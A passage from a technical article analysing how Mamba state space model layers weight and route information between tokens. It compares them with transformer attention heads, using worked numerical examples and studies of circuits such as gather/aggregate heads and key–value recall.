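The matrix behind this match, W_CᵀW_B, is 2048 × 2048, but its rank is at most 16 because it passes through only 16 modes. Everything that one channel carries from the first half of a text to the second must also fit into 16 numbers, so any block of α that connects earlier positions to later ones has rank at most 16. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu prove the general version of this for any state space model. A single channel therefore can't copy 50 tokens cleanly, since that would require a diagonal block of rank 50, but a layer can copy them by spreading the work over many channels. Mamba-2 usually has more modes, around 64 or 128.

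Softmax attention has no such bound. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* notes that one can also write the softmax's exponential as a dot product, but only between vectors with infinitely many entries. Even with two-dimensional queries and keys, a head can pick out any one of 50 tokens almost exactly by placing its keys around a circle and scaling up the dot products.

The match also depends on the residual stream only indirectly. In Mamba-1, x(t) is the output of W_in, a convolution over four tokens and a SiLU, so in terms of the residual stream the match compares each of the four tokens ending at t with each of the four ending at s. All sixteen comparisons include sigmoid values that change with the text. Mamba-2 also applies a SiLU to B and C by default. A transformer's W_QK acts directly on the normalised stream, so in this respect the match depends more on the text than a QK circuit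 does, even without the decay.

### What the decay does to the match

With the decay restored, the full formula for channel e is

```
αₑ(t,s)  =  Δₑ(s) · x(t)ᵀ · W_Cᵀ · diag( exp(Aₑₙ · τₑ(t,s)) ) · W_B · x(s)

τₑ(t,s)  =  Δₑ(s+1) + … + Δₑ(t)
```

where τ is the accumulated step. The diagonal matrix between W_C and W_B has 16 entries, one per mode, and each is the share of that mode's content that survives from s to t. Its entries change with the pair of tokens, with the channel and with every token in between. So there is no single matrix that scores all pairs.

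Decay only shrinks the match if all modes fade at the same rate, but it can change the match's sign if they fade at different rates. For example, a channel might have two modes with A = (−1, −0.1), a writing token with B = (1, 0.8) and a reading token with C = (1, −1). Without decay, the first mode contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and the second −1 × 0.8 = −0.8, so the match is 0.2.

| Accumulated step τ | First mode | Second mode | Sum | Sum if both modes had A = −1 |
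|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | −0.792 | 0.113 | 0.181 |
| 0.25 | 0.779 | −0.780 | −0.001 | 0.156 |
| 1 | 0.368 | −0.724 | −0.356 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.050 | −0.593 | −0.543 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.000 | −0.294 | −0.294 | 0.000 |

The first mode fades ten times as fast as the second, so its positive contribution disappears and leaves the negative one. Since Δ(s) is always positive, α has the sign of the sum. The weight between the same reading and writing tokens can therefore be positive or negative, depending on what lies between them. If the accumulated step is 0.1, the written value enters the output with a positive sign. Adding one more token between them, with a step of 0.9, makes the sign negative and the size about three times as large.

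In Mamba-1, the match between two tokens varies along a curve. B and C determine the size of each mode's contribution, the constants A determine how fast each contribution fades, and the tokens in between determine how far along the curve the pair is. With 16 modes, the curve can cross zero at most 15 times.

The example shows that a sign change is possible, but not how often trained models produce one. Still, the fixed matrix W_CᵀW_B quickly becomes a bad approximation as the distance between tokens grows. With the initial decay constants of −1 to −16 and a step of 0.01 per token, the slowest mode keeps 90% of its value after ten tokens and the fastest keeps 20%. After a hundred tokens, the slowest three modes keep 37%, 14% and 5%, and the fastest keeps almost nothing. So a nearby token is matched on all 16 modes, but a distant one mostly on the slowest few.

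Row n of W_C and row n of W_B form a rank-one matrix that is the same for every text and scores pairs of tokens for mode n alone. Mamba-1 has 16 such matrices per layer, and α is a weighted sum of their scores. One can study each mode separately, because mixing modes with different decays would change the output. In a transformer head, by contrast, one can mix the coordinates of queries and keys without changing any score, so a single coordinate has no meaning of its own.

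Ali and colleagues arrive at a similar reading. They write α approximately as the product of a query, C(t); a key, B(s) times the step size; and a history term H, which is the decay. But the preprint of their paper has an error in the formula for H. In the unrolled recurrence, A multiplies the accumulated step inside the exponential. The preprint writes this correctly in one line, but from the next line on it moves A outside, where it multiplies the exponential. With A = −1 and an accumulated step of 0.2, the correct factor is 0.819, while the misplaced A gives −1.221, which has the wrong sign and grows in magnitude with distance. The 2025 conference version has A inside throughout.

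Their approximation replaces the softplus that produces Δ with a ReLU, which sets negative inputs to exactly zero. Tokens with a negative input then neither write to the state nor cause any decay. This makes the formula easier to read but loses the slow decay that builds up over many small steps. A hundred tokens with a step of 0.01 each add up to a step of 1, which leaves 37% of a mode with A = −1, whereas the ReLU version would leave 100%.

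### The step size as write strength and as clock

The remaining factor, Δₑ(s), scales what token s adds to the state. Han and colleagues call it an input gate and suggest that a model can learn large values for useful tokens, such as image patches that show the main object, and small values for background.

Δ sets both how strongly a layer writes a token into its state and how much of the earlier state decays. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), a study of why Mamba models fail at retrieval, therefore describes a high Δ as nearly resetting the state. In the simplified write rule, a layer that writes strongly through a high Δ also forgets, but a large B or x strengthens the write without increasing the decay.

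After such a reset, no later query can recover the lost information from that channel. In a transformer, later queries can still attend to the tokens that came before a very relevant one.

The accumulated step is like a clock whose speed depends on the text, and each channel has its own. A hundred tokens with a step of 0.01 advance the clock as far as one token with a step of 1. The decay also makes the memory depend on token order. Suppose two tokens each write a value of 1 into a mode with A = −1, one with a step of 2 and the other with a step of 0.1. The memory ends at 1.905 if the token with the large step comes first, and at 1.135 if it comes second. Han and colleagues point out that plain linear attention would give the same result in either order. Dao and Gu likewise describe the decay as a data-dependent replacement for the positional embeddings that transformers use to represent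 order.

A token k between s and t enters αₑ(t,s) only through one number, Δₑ(k), which depends on k and its convolution window, not on how well k matches s or t. The weight therefore combines a comparison of s and t, through B and C, with a sum of Δ over individual tokens. A transformer without special position terms has only the comparison.

### One query and one key for all channels

Ali and colleagues count a separate matrix for each channel and each of its N state modes, and conclude that Mamba has about 100 × N times as many attention matrices as a transformer. They base this on small vision models, comparing 384 channels with 3 heads. The count overstates how much the matrices vary because, as they also observe, only A and Δ differ between channels, so each channel weights the same 16 products Cₙ(t)Bₙ(s) in its own way.

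In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu call this multi-value attention. Ordinary multi-head attention gives each head its own query, key and value. A mamba-370m layer has 2048 heads, each one channel wide with its own value, but they all share one query and one key. The paper compared several such arrangements in Mamba-2 with equal parameter counts and memory sizes, and this one performed best.

Because step sizes differ between channels, the same pair of tokens can have a positive match in one channel and a negative match in another. If two channels both have the constants from the table, but the accumulated step between the tokens is 0.1 in one and 1 in the other, their matches are 0.113 and −0.356. This is one source of the positive and negative weights that cancel when an interpreter averages α over channels. The step sizes are not fully independent, though. Since W_Δ passes through 64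 numbers, all 2048 step sizes depend on only 64 directions in x.

### Mamba-2: one decay per head

Since all the modes in a Mamba-2 head share one decay, the token weight for head h is a product of three numbers:

```
αₕ(t,s)  =  C(t)·B(s)   ×   Δₕ(s)   ×   exp( Aₕ · τₕ(t,s) )
            match           write       decay
```

The write and decay factors are positive, so the match alone determines the sign of α. In the last column of the table above, the sum shrinks from 0.200 towards zero and never crosses it. All heads in a Mamba-2 layer use the same B and C, so they give each pair of tokens the same sign. The heads can differ only in their write and decay factors. Averaging α over them therefore can't make positive and negative weights cancel.

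Over the whole text, a head's weights form the matrix L ⊙ CBᵀ, where CBᵀ holds the matches for all pairs of tokens and the mask L holds the write and decay factors. If every entry of L on and below the diagonal is one, the result is linear attention. The analogy with a QK circuit holds best here, since the whole layer uses one matrix of matches. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* uses the same split and calls the factors content alignment, input gating and temporal decay.

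The match alone does not determine which token gets the most weight. Suppose an earlier token s₁ has a match of 2, a later token s₂ has a match of 1, and both have the same write factor. The earlier token gets the larger weight only if more than half of the memory survives from s₁ to s₂. A small weight in Mamba-2 can come from a poor match, a small write factor, or decay after the source token, and an interpreter has to check which. This simple check does not work in Mamba-1, because one mode can fade while another in the same channel persists.

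### Compared with softmax attention

A softmax weight depends on every token up to t, because the weights share a denominator. For example, two tokens with scores 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a third token with a score of 2 appears anywhere before t, the weights become 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, so the first token loses almost half its weight although its score hasn't changed. In Mamba, a token more than three positions before s is outside the convolution window and has no effect on α(t,s). A token between s and t affects α(t,s) only through the decay. This applies within a single layer, but in deeper layers x(s) already contains information from earlier tokens.

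Other tokens don't affect the ratio between two softmax weights, but they can affect it in Mamba. In the softmax example, the first token has 7.4 times the weight of the second both before and after the third arrives, because the denominator cancels. In Mamba-2, the tokens from s₁ to s₂ change the ratio of α(t,s₁) to α(t,s₂), but those after s₂ don't, as long as C at position t stays the same. In Mamba-1, the tokens after s₂ also change the ratio, because they shift the balance between modes that decay quickly and modes that decay slowly.

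| | Softmax head | Mamba-1 channel | Mamba-2 head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that affect the weight of s at t | all up to t | those from s to t, and three before s | those from s to t, and three before s |
| Sign of the weight | positive | either, and it can change with the tokens in between | either, set by the match |
| Weights sum to 1 | yes | no | no |
| Effect of a token between s and t | scales all other weights equally | weakens older tokens, mode by mode | weakens all older tokens by one factor |
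| Query and key | one pair per head | one pair for all channels | one pair for all heads |

A softmax head has to distribute a total weight of 1 even if no token is relevant. Transformers often put the excess weight on an uninformative token, called an attention sink. Dao and Gu mention this as one reason to drop the softmax. A Mamba channel has no softmax, so it can give every token a weight close to zero. Its weight can still concentrate on one token, as it does on the first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B.

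Softmax attention can also spread its weight too thinly. If ten thousand tokens have similar scores, each gets about a ten-thousandth of the weight. Mamba avoids this through exponential forgetting. A nearby token keeps its weight no matter how much text came before it, and text from long ago contributes little. *SEMA* (2025), which proposes an attention layer modelled on Mamba, points out this forgetting. It also argues that Mamba's weights don't disperse because adding keys after the reading position leaves the output unchanged. That can't explain the difference, since it holds for any causal model, including a transformer language model.

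Without normalisation, the size of the input matters more. B and C are linear in x, so if x doubles at every position while Δ stays the same, every match becomes four times as large and the output eight times as large. Han and colleagues explain that tokens with long vectors get more weight at every position that reads them and may crowd out the rest, which could make training unstable. However, the evidence that Mamba needs a softmax-like denominator is weak. Dao and Gu tried adding one to Mamba-2, along with functions that make the dot product behave more like a softmax, and did not find enough improvement to adopt either.

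### Mamba-3: a rotation that depends on the text

Mamba-3 makes the match depend on the tokens in between again, this time through rotation. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, replace the real-valued memory of Mamba-2 with a complex-valued one. In real numbers, this means that the modes come in pairs. At each token, the layer shrinks every pair by the head's common decay and turns it by an angle Δθ, where θ also comes from the input. *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a post on the derivation, gives the resulting match as

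```
C(t)ᵀ · R(t) · R(t−1) · … · R(s+1) · B(s)
```

where each R is the rotation applied at one token. Rotations in a plane add up, so for each pair of modes the whole product is a single rotation by the sum of the angles. With one pair of modes, B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 0), the match is the cosine of that sum. It is 1 if the tokens in between don't turn the memory, 0 after a quarter turn and −1 after a half turn. So the sign can flip even though the decay factors out as it does in Mamba-2.

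Many transformers also rotate queries and keys, using rotary position embedding (RoPE). In RoPE, the angle depends only on how far apart two tokens are, so a head has one scoring matrix per distance, the same for all texts. In Mamba-3, the angle depends on which tokens come between them. Lahoti and colleagues avoid rotating the memory by rotating B and C in advance, which leaves an ordinary dot product inside the recurrence. This makes the layer fast but doesn't restore a fixed QK circuit, because the rotated B(s) depends on all tokens up to s, not just on x(s).

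The rotation lets a weight's sign carry the answer to a task. In the parity task, a model must say whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. If every 1 rotates the memory by half a turn and every 0 leaves it alone, a value written at the start comes back with a positive sign after an even number of ones and a negative sign after an odd number, so the sign of α gives the answer. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 can't do this because their decay factors lie between 0 and 1 and can't flip a sign. In tests by Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-3 solved arithmetic tasks of this type almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 and a Mamba-3 without the rotation did no better than guessing. A fixed-gate map of the successful model would hold the angles at their recorded values, so it would contain the answer without showing how the model worked it out.

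Mamba-3 changes the other factors too. In Mamba-2, the write factor of a token is Δ(s). Mamba-3 uses a more accurate rule for discretising the underlying equation, with a mixing value λ between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the data. Working out its recurrence for a reader later than s gives a write factor of

```
λ(s)·Δ(s)  +  (1 − λ(s+1))·Δ(s+1)
```

so the strength with which a token writes also depends on the token after it. With λ = 0.5 at both tokens, a step of 0.1 at s and a step of 1 at the next token, the factor is 0.55, compared with 0.1 in Mamba-2.

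Lahoti and colleagues also normalise B and C, which stops input vectors with large norms from inflating the match, and then add learned biases to both. With these biases, part of the match depends on the content of only one token, or of neither. In a variant meant to use hardware better, B and C each consist of several vectors. With four of each, every pair of tokens has sixteen matches instead of one.

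### Influence through a chain of gates

*Transformers are SSMs* treats Mamba-2 as a form of masked attention, but comparing its heads to a transformer's pairwise weighting of tokens requires care. *Causal Volterra Dynamics of Mamba* (ICML 2026) proves that, in the limit of very many tokens, a single Mamba-3 head converges to a Volterra equation, in which the present state depends on an integral over the past with exponentially fading weight. Transformers have a different known description in that limit, in which each token responds to the others through an average over pairwise interactions. The difference arises because one token's influence on another in the Mamba-3 head passes through all the gates between them, rather than through a single pairwise weight. The result covers the rotation and includes Mamba-2 as a special case. It assumes a scaling that keeps the memory's horizon constant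 as the number of tokens grows.

In a Mamba-2 head, the gates between two tokens affect the weight only through the accumulated step, so two different passages with the same total step cause the same decay. In Mamba-3, the accumulated angles must also match, and with 128 modes there are 64 of these angles. We can read off these totals exactly for a given text, but predicting them for a new text requires knowing what Δ and θ depend on, which we can't learn from the matrices behind B and C.

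## What is carried from input to output, in one layer and through several

Token weights measure how strongly a Mamba layer draws on each earlier token, but not what it reads from that token or what it writes to the output. In a transformer head, the learned matrix W_OV determines both, and it is the same for every text. Each channel of a Mamba layer has its own matrix of this kind, but no single matrix does this for the whole layer.

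### What one layer passes on

Without the convolution and the normalisation scale, the fixed-gate map of a block from position s to position t shortens to

```
M(t,s)   =  W_out · diag( d(t,s) ) · W_in

dₑ(t,s)  =  gₑ(t) · αₑ(t,s) · σₑ(s)
```

The vector d(t,s) now combines all the factors that depend on the text. Its entry for each channel is the product of the output gate, the token weight and the recorded sigmoid.

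The two omitted steps change only the entries of d. In mamba-370m the convolution spans four positions, but a token enters the recurrence at only three. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found that the convolution's weights for the token three places back are always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code.

A transformer head has one attention weight per pair of tokens, which rescales the whole matrix W_OV. A Mamba layer instead has a vector d of 2048 numbers per pair, one for each channel. These numbers sit between W_out and W_in, and they factor out only if they are all equal. Suppose two channels read the same direction in the stream, one that marks names, but write to different directions p and q. A name at token s then arrives at token t mostly as p if d is (0.9, 0.1) on these channels, and mostly as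 q if d is (0.1, 0.9). Rescaling a single matrix cannot give both results. The product W_out W_in depends on the weights alone, but it describes the layer only when d is the same for every channel.

The difficulty disappears if each channel counts as a separate head:

```
M(t,s)  =  Σₑ dₑ(t,s) · (column e of W_out) · (row e of W_in)
```

Column e of W_out times row e of W_in is a rank-one matrix that is the same for every text. Channel e reads a single number from the stream, the component along its row of W_in, and writes that number along its column of W_out. The 2048 channels are the one-channel heads of the previous section, now with dₑ as their attention patterns. Each moves one number per token, whereas a transformer head of width 64 can move 64. The maps that Zimerman and colleagues built for Mamba-1 are these patterns dₑ, with the convolution included. Because they leave out W_in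 and W_out, they show where information moves but not what that information is.

One can read a channel's row and column in terms of vocabulary, as Elhage and colleagues do with OV circuits. Multiplying the row by W_E gives a score for each token the channel could respond to, and multiplying W_U by the column gives a score for each token it could promote. In a transformer, softmax weights are positive, so the OV circuit alone determines whether a head promotes or suppresses a token. In Mamba-1, however, αₑ can take either sign and the gate can be slightly negative, so the same channel can promote its tokens in one text and suppress them in another.

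Like state modes, the channels of Mamba-1 can't be regrouped into more convenient units, since each has its own decay, sigmoid and gate. Mamba-2 comes closer to a transformer because the channels in a head share one token weight. For a head h with 64 channels,

```
Mₕ(t,s)  =  αₕ(t,s) · W_out,ₕ · diag( gₕ(t) ⊙ σₕ(s) ) · W_in,ₕ
```

up to a normalisation scale for the head. The token weight is now a single number in front, but the gate and the sigmoid still differ between channels. Pitorro and Treviso removed the SiLU, and with it the sigmoid, at little cost in translation quality, which leaves the gate as the only obstacle. The minimal model in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* has no gate, SiLU or decay. All its channels share the same token weight, so the layer has a value map that depends on weights alone. The next section shows what one can read from it.

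### Counting the terms, and what an average loses

With 2048 channels and 16 state modes, the map between one pair of tokens in mamba-370m has 32,768 terms per layer, or about 1.6 million over the model's 48 layers. Each layer builds its terms from a smaller set of learned parts, with 16 scoring matrices, one per mode, and 2048 value maps, one per channel. The number of data-dependent values grows with the length of the text. A text of 100 tokens has 5050 pairs of a reading token and a source token, so one layer has over 10 million values of dₑ(t,s). Pitorro and Treviso conclude that inspecting every map by hand is not feasible in Mamba-1.

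The usual solution, averaging the token weights over channels, lets positive and negative weights cancel and ignores the direction in which each channel writes. Suppose two channels hold the same input value, 1, and write along p and −p. If their weights are 0.5 and −0.5, the average weight is 0, but the layer writes 0.5p + 0.5p = p. If both weights are 0.5, the average is 0.5, but the layer writes 0.5p − 0.5p = 0. So a token can affect the output but have an average weight of 0, or have a large average weight but no effect.

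The vector-length version of *LATIM* handles both cases correctly because it measures the contribution's length only after applying W_out. But it reduces the contribution to one number per pair of tokens and discards its direction. Another version of *LATIM* takes the dot product of the contribution with the output embedding of a chosen word, which gives the direct effect on that word's logit.

### Two layers

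With all the data-dependent multipliers fixed, a stack of Mamba layers expands into paths just as an attention-only transformer does. Let M₁ and M₂ be the maps of two layers over all positions at once. Apart from the additive constants and the scale of the final normalisation,

```
logits  =  W_U · (I + M₂) · (I + M₁) · W_E · tokens

        =  W_U · ( I  +  M₁  +  M₂  +  M₂M₁ ) · W_E · tokens

(M₂M₁)(t,s)  =  Σ_s≤m≤t  M₂(t,m) · M₁(m,s)
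```

The first three terms are the direct path and the two one-layer paths, as in a transformer. M₂M₁ sums over the paths on which layer 1 moves information from s to an intermediate position m and layer 2 moves it on to t. The sum includes m = s, where layer 1 only transforms the token in place, and m = t, where layer 2 does the same.

The following example shows how much of token 1 reaches position 3. Each layer has one channel, and the output of layer 1 feeds directly into layer 2.

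| Intermediate position m | Layer 1 weight, 1 → m | Layer 2 weight, m → 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.7 |

If the layer 1 weight from token 1 to position 2 were −0.5 instead, the total would be −0.1, although the path through position 2 would be as strong as before. Attention weights are never negative, so paths can't cancel like this in the pattern of a transformer's virtual head. For Mamba, an interpreter has to look at the intermediate positions separately.

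Written out by channel, with i for a channel of layer 1 and j for a channel of layer 2, the same term is

```
(M₂M₁)(t,s)  =  Σⱼ Σᵢ  [ Σ_m d²ⱼ(t,m) · d¹ᵢ(m,s) ]  ·  Vⱼᵢ  ·  (column j of W_out²)(row i of W_in¹)

Vⱼᵢ          =  (row j of W_in²) · (column i of W_out¹)
```

Elhage and colleagues call Vⱼᵢ a virtual weight. It measures how strongly channel j of layer 2 reads what channel i of layer 1 writes, and it is the same for every text. Only the bracket, a sum over intermediate positions, depends on the data. We can therefore calculate from the weights alone which channels are connected and how strongly. This also works for layers far apart in the stack, because layers add to the stream without overwriting it.

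Few of these connections will be exactly zero. The 48 layers of mamba-370m have 98,304 channels that all write into a stream of 1024 numbers, so their write directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues describe the same crowding in transformers and expect it to make the stream hard to interpret.

### Forty-eight layers, and how analysts prune

A path through a deeper model passes through some of the layers and skips the rest. A 48-layer model has 2⁴⁸ such paths, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and most of them involve many layers. One direct path skips every layer, 48 paths pass through one layer, 1128 through two and 17,296 through three. Even the two-layer paths become numerous when separated by channel, with about 4.7 billion channel pairs across the model.

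No one enumerates all 2.8 × 10¹⁴ of these paths. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso instead used a graph of connections to study how mamba-370m completes a sentence with the right person's name. The graph's nodes are the embedding, the 48 layers and the output, and each node connects to every later one. This gives 1225 connections, and every path is a chain of them.

To test a connection from one layer to a later one, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced what the earlier layer contributes to the later layer's input with what it writes when one of the names in the prompt is different. If the prediction hardly changes, the connection doesn't matter for the task. ACDC, an existing algorithm, tests connections one at a time, running the model for each. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the connections at once. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ranked the connections by these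 estimates and searched for the smallest set that still gave 85% accuracy, compared with about 96% for the whole model. They then ran ACDC on that set, with separate connections for the parts inside each layer, and the resulting circuit scored 88% on held-out prompts.

They also pruned whole layers by repeatedly dropping the layer whose removal reduced accuracy least. About half the layers could be removed with little effect. Halving the depth reduces the number of subsets of layers to its square root, but 24 layers still have 2²⁴ subsets, nearly 17 million. The transformer GPT-2 Small was about as robust to this pruning.

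When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replace part of a layer's input, the layer recomputes its selection values and output gate from the new input. The test therefore measures the earlier layer's full effect on the later one, so a connection in this graph can matter even if every fixed-gate path along it is weak.

### Five ways for one layer to affect another

An earlier layer can affect a later one only by writing to the residual stream. The later Mamba layer computes five quantities from the stream: the channel inputs x, the write vector B, the read vector C, the step size Δ and the output gate g. The earlier layer's effect through each quantity is a separate kind of composition.

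| Earlier layer feeds | Position where it must write | What changes in the later layer | Closest transformer counterpart | In the fixed-gate expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (x) | source token | what the layer moves | V-composition | yes |
| B | source token | how well later readers match the token | K-composition | no |
| C | reading token | which stored tokens the reader matches | Q-composition | no |
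| Δ | source, reading token or any token between | write strength, and how much older content survives | none | no |
| Output gate | reading token | how much of each channel reaches the stream | none | no |

The convolution widens each of these positions by a few tokens, except in the gate's row, because the gate bypasses the convolution. The fixed sigmoids and normalisation scales also depend on the outputs of earlier layers, but they only adjust the routes already in the table.

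The expansion keeps only the first row because M₂ already contains the recorded B, C, Δ and g. For example, suppose a channel in layer 2 holds a value of 2 in a mode with A = −1 and reads it at the next token with C = 1. If Δ at that token is 0.1, the stored value contributes 1.81 to the output. If layer 1 writes something at that token that raises Δ to 2, most of the stored value decays before the channel reads it, and the contribution drops to 0.27. The fixed-gate map for this text contains Δ = 2, so it gives the old token the correct small weight. But no term with M₁ in it contains the 1.54 drop, because layer 1 caused it by changing Δ, without sending any value through layer 2.

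In a transformer, the same limitation applies to Q- and K-composition, as in the induction heads described earlier. Mamba adds the Δ and gate routes. A layer that writes at a token between the source and the reader can weaken the link between them, even though that token takes no part in the match. Mamba also does not need the K-composition that induction heads use, because its convolution lets B(s) depend on the previous token within a single block.

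The five routes are harder to separate in Mamba-1 than the three are in a transformer. A transformer head has separate learned matrices for query, key and value, so an earlier layer can write in a direction that affects the query alone. Mamba-1 computes B, C and Δ from the same vector x(t) that supplies the channel inputs. Anything that changes B therefore also changes some channel's value, even if the output gate later suppresses that channel. Only the gate has its own projection from the stream. Mamba-2 computes the selection values in parallel with the channel inputs, so an earlier layer can affect one without the other.

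In transformers, K- and Q-composition can be handled by expanding the attention scores into paths too, and this works in part for Mamba. With the sigmoids fixed, and apart from biases, x(s), B(s), C(t) and g(t) are all linear in the stream, so each splits into a share from the embedding and one from every earlier layer. A layer's output multiplies the four together. In the last layer of mamba-370m, each has 48 possible sources, which gives 48⁴, or about 5.3 million, combinations for a single pair of tokens. The step size doesn't split this way because it passes through a softplus and then, for the decay, an exponential.

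### Gather and aggregate heads

Trained Mamba models seem to use several layers together. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied how language models answer multiple-choice questions, where the model must output the letter of the right option. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, with Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses Mamba-1 layers, and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama. They tested the models on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%.

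They first removed layers from the end of each model. Scores on tests of factual knowledge fell steadily, but MMLU accuracy held up until removing one particular layer made it collapse. They kept the smallest model from before the collapse and removed its layers one at a time, restoring each before testing the next. The last two layers were critical for MMLU, but removing either hardly affected the knowledge scores. Within those two layers they then searched for the heads that mattered, treating each Mamba-1 channel as a head, and switched off all the others.

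The table shows MMLU accuracy in per cent with only the critical heads of these two layers switched on. All earlier layers stay intact.

| Critical heads kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both layers | 66.3 | 58.9 | 52.3 |
| In the later layer only | 24.4 | 42.2 | 35.9 |
| In the earlier layer only | 25.6 | 38.0 | 39.4 |
| In neither | 25.6 | 29.8 | 25.0 |
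| Number of critical heads (earlier + later) | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 4 + 4 |

In all three models, a handful of heads restores most of the accuracy. In Falcon-Mamba-7B it is eight channels out of 16,384 in the two layers. (The paper's text speaks of four, but its results list four in each layer.)

Bick and colleagues explain the pairs as two steps. In the earlier layer, a gather head collects information from each answer option into the newline token that ends it. In the later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt uses the newline token of the right option to retrieve its letter. The term M₂M₁ in the two-layer expansion represents this process, with the newlines as intermediate positions.

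The table supports this much better for the transformer than for the Mamba models. In Llama, neither head is any use without the other, as one would expect if the aggregate head reads what the gather head wrote. Bick and colleagues describe a similar collapse to near-random accuracy in the Mamba models, but in their results either layer's heads alone score well above chance. Adding the separate gains from each layer's heads gives a rough prediction of the accuracy with both. For Falcon-Mamba-7B this predicts 50.3% against a measured 52.3%, so the heads might be working almost independently. For Llamba-8B it predicts 50.4% against a measured 58.9%, and for Llama 24.4% against 66.3%. Accuracies need not add up this way, but on this evidence the case for composition in Falcon-Mamba-7B is weak.

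In a second, more direct test of the mechanism, Bick and colleagues restricted the token weights of the remaining heads. Gather heads could only move information within an answer option to its last token, and aggregate heads could only draw on those last tokens. In the expansion, this deletes every intermediate position except the newlines. They report that accuracy in all three models stayed the same as without the restriction, which shows that the proposed routes between tokens are enough for the heads to maintain that accuracy. The comparison is presumably with the pruned models, since the four aggregate channels in Falcon-Mamba-7B recover only 86% of the score of the model before head pruning.

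It doesn't show which of the five kinds of composition connects the heads. The letter could travel by the value route, which the fixed-gate expansion includes. But the aggregate head also has to choose the right newline, and that choice depends on B, C and Δ. An expansion of one answered question would show the letter passing through its newline to the end of the prompt, but would take the choice of newline as given. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses targeted ablations to find out which of Q-, K- and V-composition a two-layer transformer relies on. In a similar experiment on Mamba, one could compute the later layer's B from a stream without the gather heads' output, leaving the layer's other inputs unchanged, and then do the same for C, Δ, the gate and the value.

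Bick and colleagues also found that the Mamba models aggregate less precisely. Their aggregate heads draw on the right newlines but also on neighbouring tokens. To measure the effect, they built another version of Llamba by training each Mamba-2 layer separately to imitate the matching Llama layer. It nearly matched Llama on the knowledge tests, with 64% against 69%, but reached only 33% on MMLU, against 67%. Putting back one original Llama layer at a time made little difference or lowered the score, except at layer 17, where it raised MMLU to 50%. Putting back a single attention head of that layer gave 44%, and a second head brought it to 50%. In Zamba2-7B, which mixes Mamba-2 and attention layers, stopping nine attention heads from aggregating at the last token cut MMLU from 64.3% to 34.9%, so this aggregation evidently happens in the attention layers.

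Pruning a Mamba model to a few heads can mislead in two ways. Bick and colleagues warn that the two cooperating layers need not be adjacent, and that removing layers is a poor way to find them when they aren't. The heads found may also not be the only ones that can do the job. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) examines the common practice of labelling the most active units as the circuit. It tests this on the state sink in Mamba-2, where high Δ values concentrate on boundary tokens such as newlines, and finds that the labels for individual heads fail under intervention. Bick and colleagues chose their heads by removing them and measuring the damage, which is safer, but their results still suggest a lot of overlap between heads. When they disabled the 30 heads that mattered most in a separate key–value lookup test, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 68.1% to 38.7%, while Llamba-8B's fell only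 from 60.7% to 58.1%.

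## A worked case: recalling key–value pairs

Freezing attention patterns explains a transformer best when the weights also account for the patterns, as in the largest-integer model of Gross and colleagues. The clearest Mamba case is *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (September 2026), a study of associative recall, the task of looking up a value given earlier in the text. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues reduce a Mamba layer to the parts needed for recall, build by hand a circuit that solves the task, and compare it with trained weights.

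### The task and the simplified layer

A prompt lists key–value pairs and then repeats one of the keys. The model must output that key's value, so after "cat 6 dog 3 dog" the answer is 3. In the multi-query version, N_f pairs come first and N_f queries follow, separated by random tokens. Half the vocabulary serves as keys and the other half as values, and no key appears in two pairs. Every prompt has new random pairings, so the model can't store them in its weights and has to use its memory.

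The simplified layer has no output gate, SiLU, step size, decay, biases, normalisation or skip connection:

```
x(t)       =  conv( W_in W_E token(t−1),  W_in W_E token(t) )
B(t)       =  W_B x(t)
C(t)       =  W_C x(t)
h(t)       =  h(t−1) + x(t) B(t)ᵀ
y(t)       =  h(t) C(t)
logits(t)  =  W_Eᵀ W_out y(t)
```

The vector token(t) has a 1 in the position of the token and 0 everywhere else. The memory h is a table with one row per channel and one column per state mode. Since nothing decays and there is no step size, the token weight α(t,s) is C(t)·B(s) in every channel. The layer's output is a product of x, B and C, which all depend on the tokens, so it is linear in x only if B and C are held fixed, although Koren and colleagues call the layer linear.

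### The circuit, step by step

In the first version of the circuit, every vocabulary entry has its own coordinate, so the residual stream width D and the number of modes N both equal the vocabulary size V. There are 2D channels.

1. W_in copies each token's embedding into both halves of the channels. The convolution then delays the first half by one position and leaves the second half alone, so x(t) holds the previous token and the current one side by side.
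2. W_B reads only the first half, so B(t) is the previous token. W_C reads only the second half, so C(t) is the current token.
3. The layer adds x(t)B(t)ᵀ to its memory. At the token "3" in the example, this puts the value 3 in the column for "dog".
4. At the query "dog", C(t) selects the column for "dog", which contains the value 3 in the second half of the channels.
5. W_out keeps the second half and discards the first, and the unembedding turns the result into a logit for 3.

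The table shows how each position contributes to the output at the final "dog".

| Position | Current token (the value carried) | Previous token (the key in B) | Match with the query "dog" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | none | 0 | none |
| 2 | 6 | cat | 0 | none |
| 3 | dog | 6 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 3 | dog | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | dog | 3 | 0 | none |

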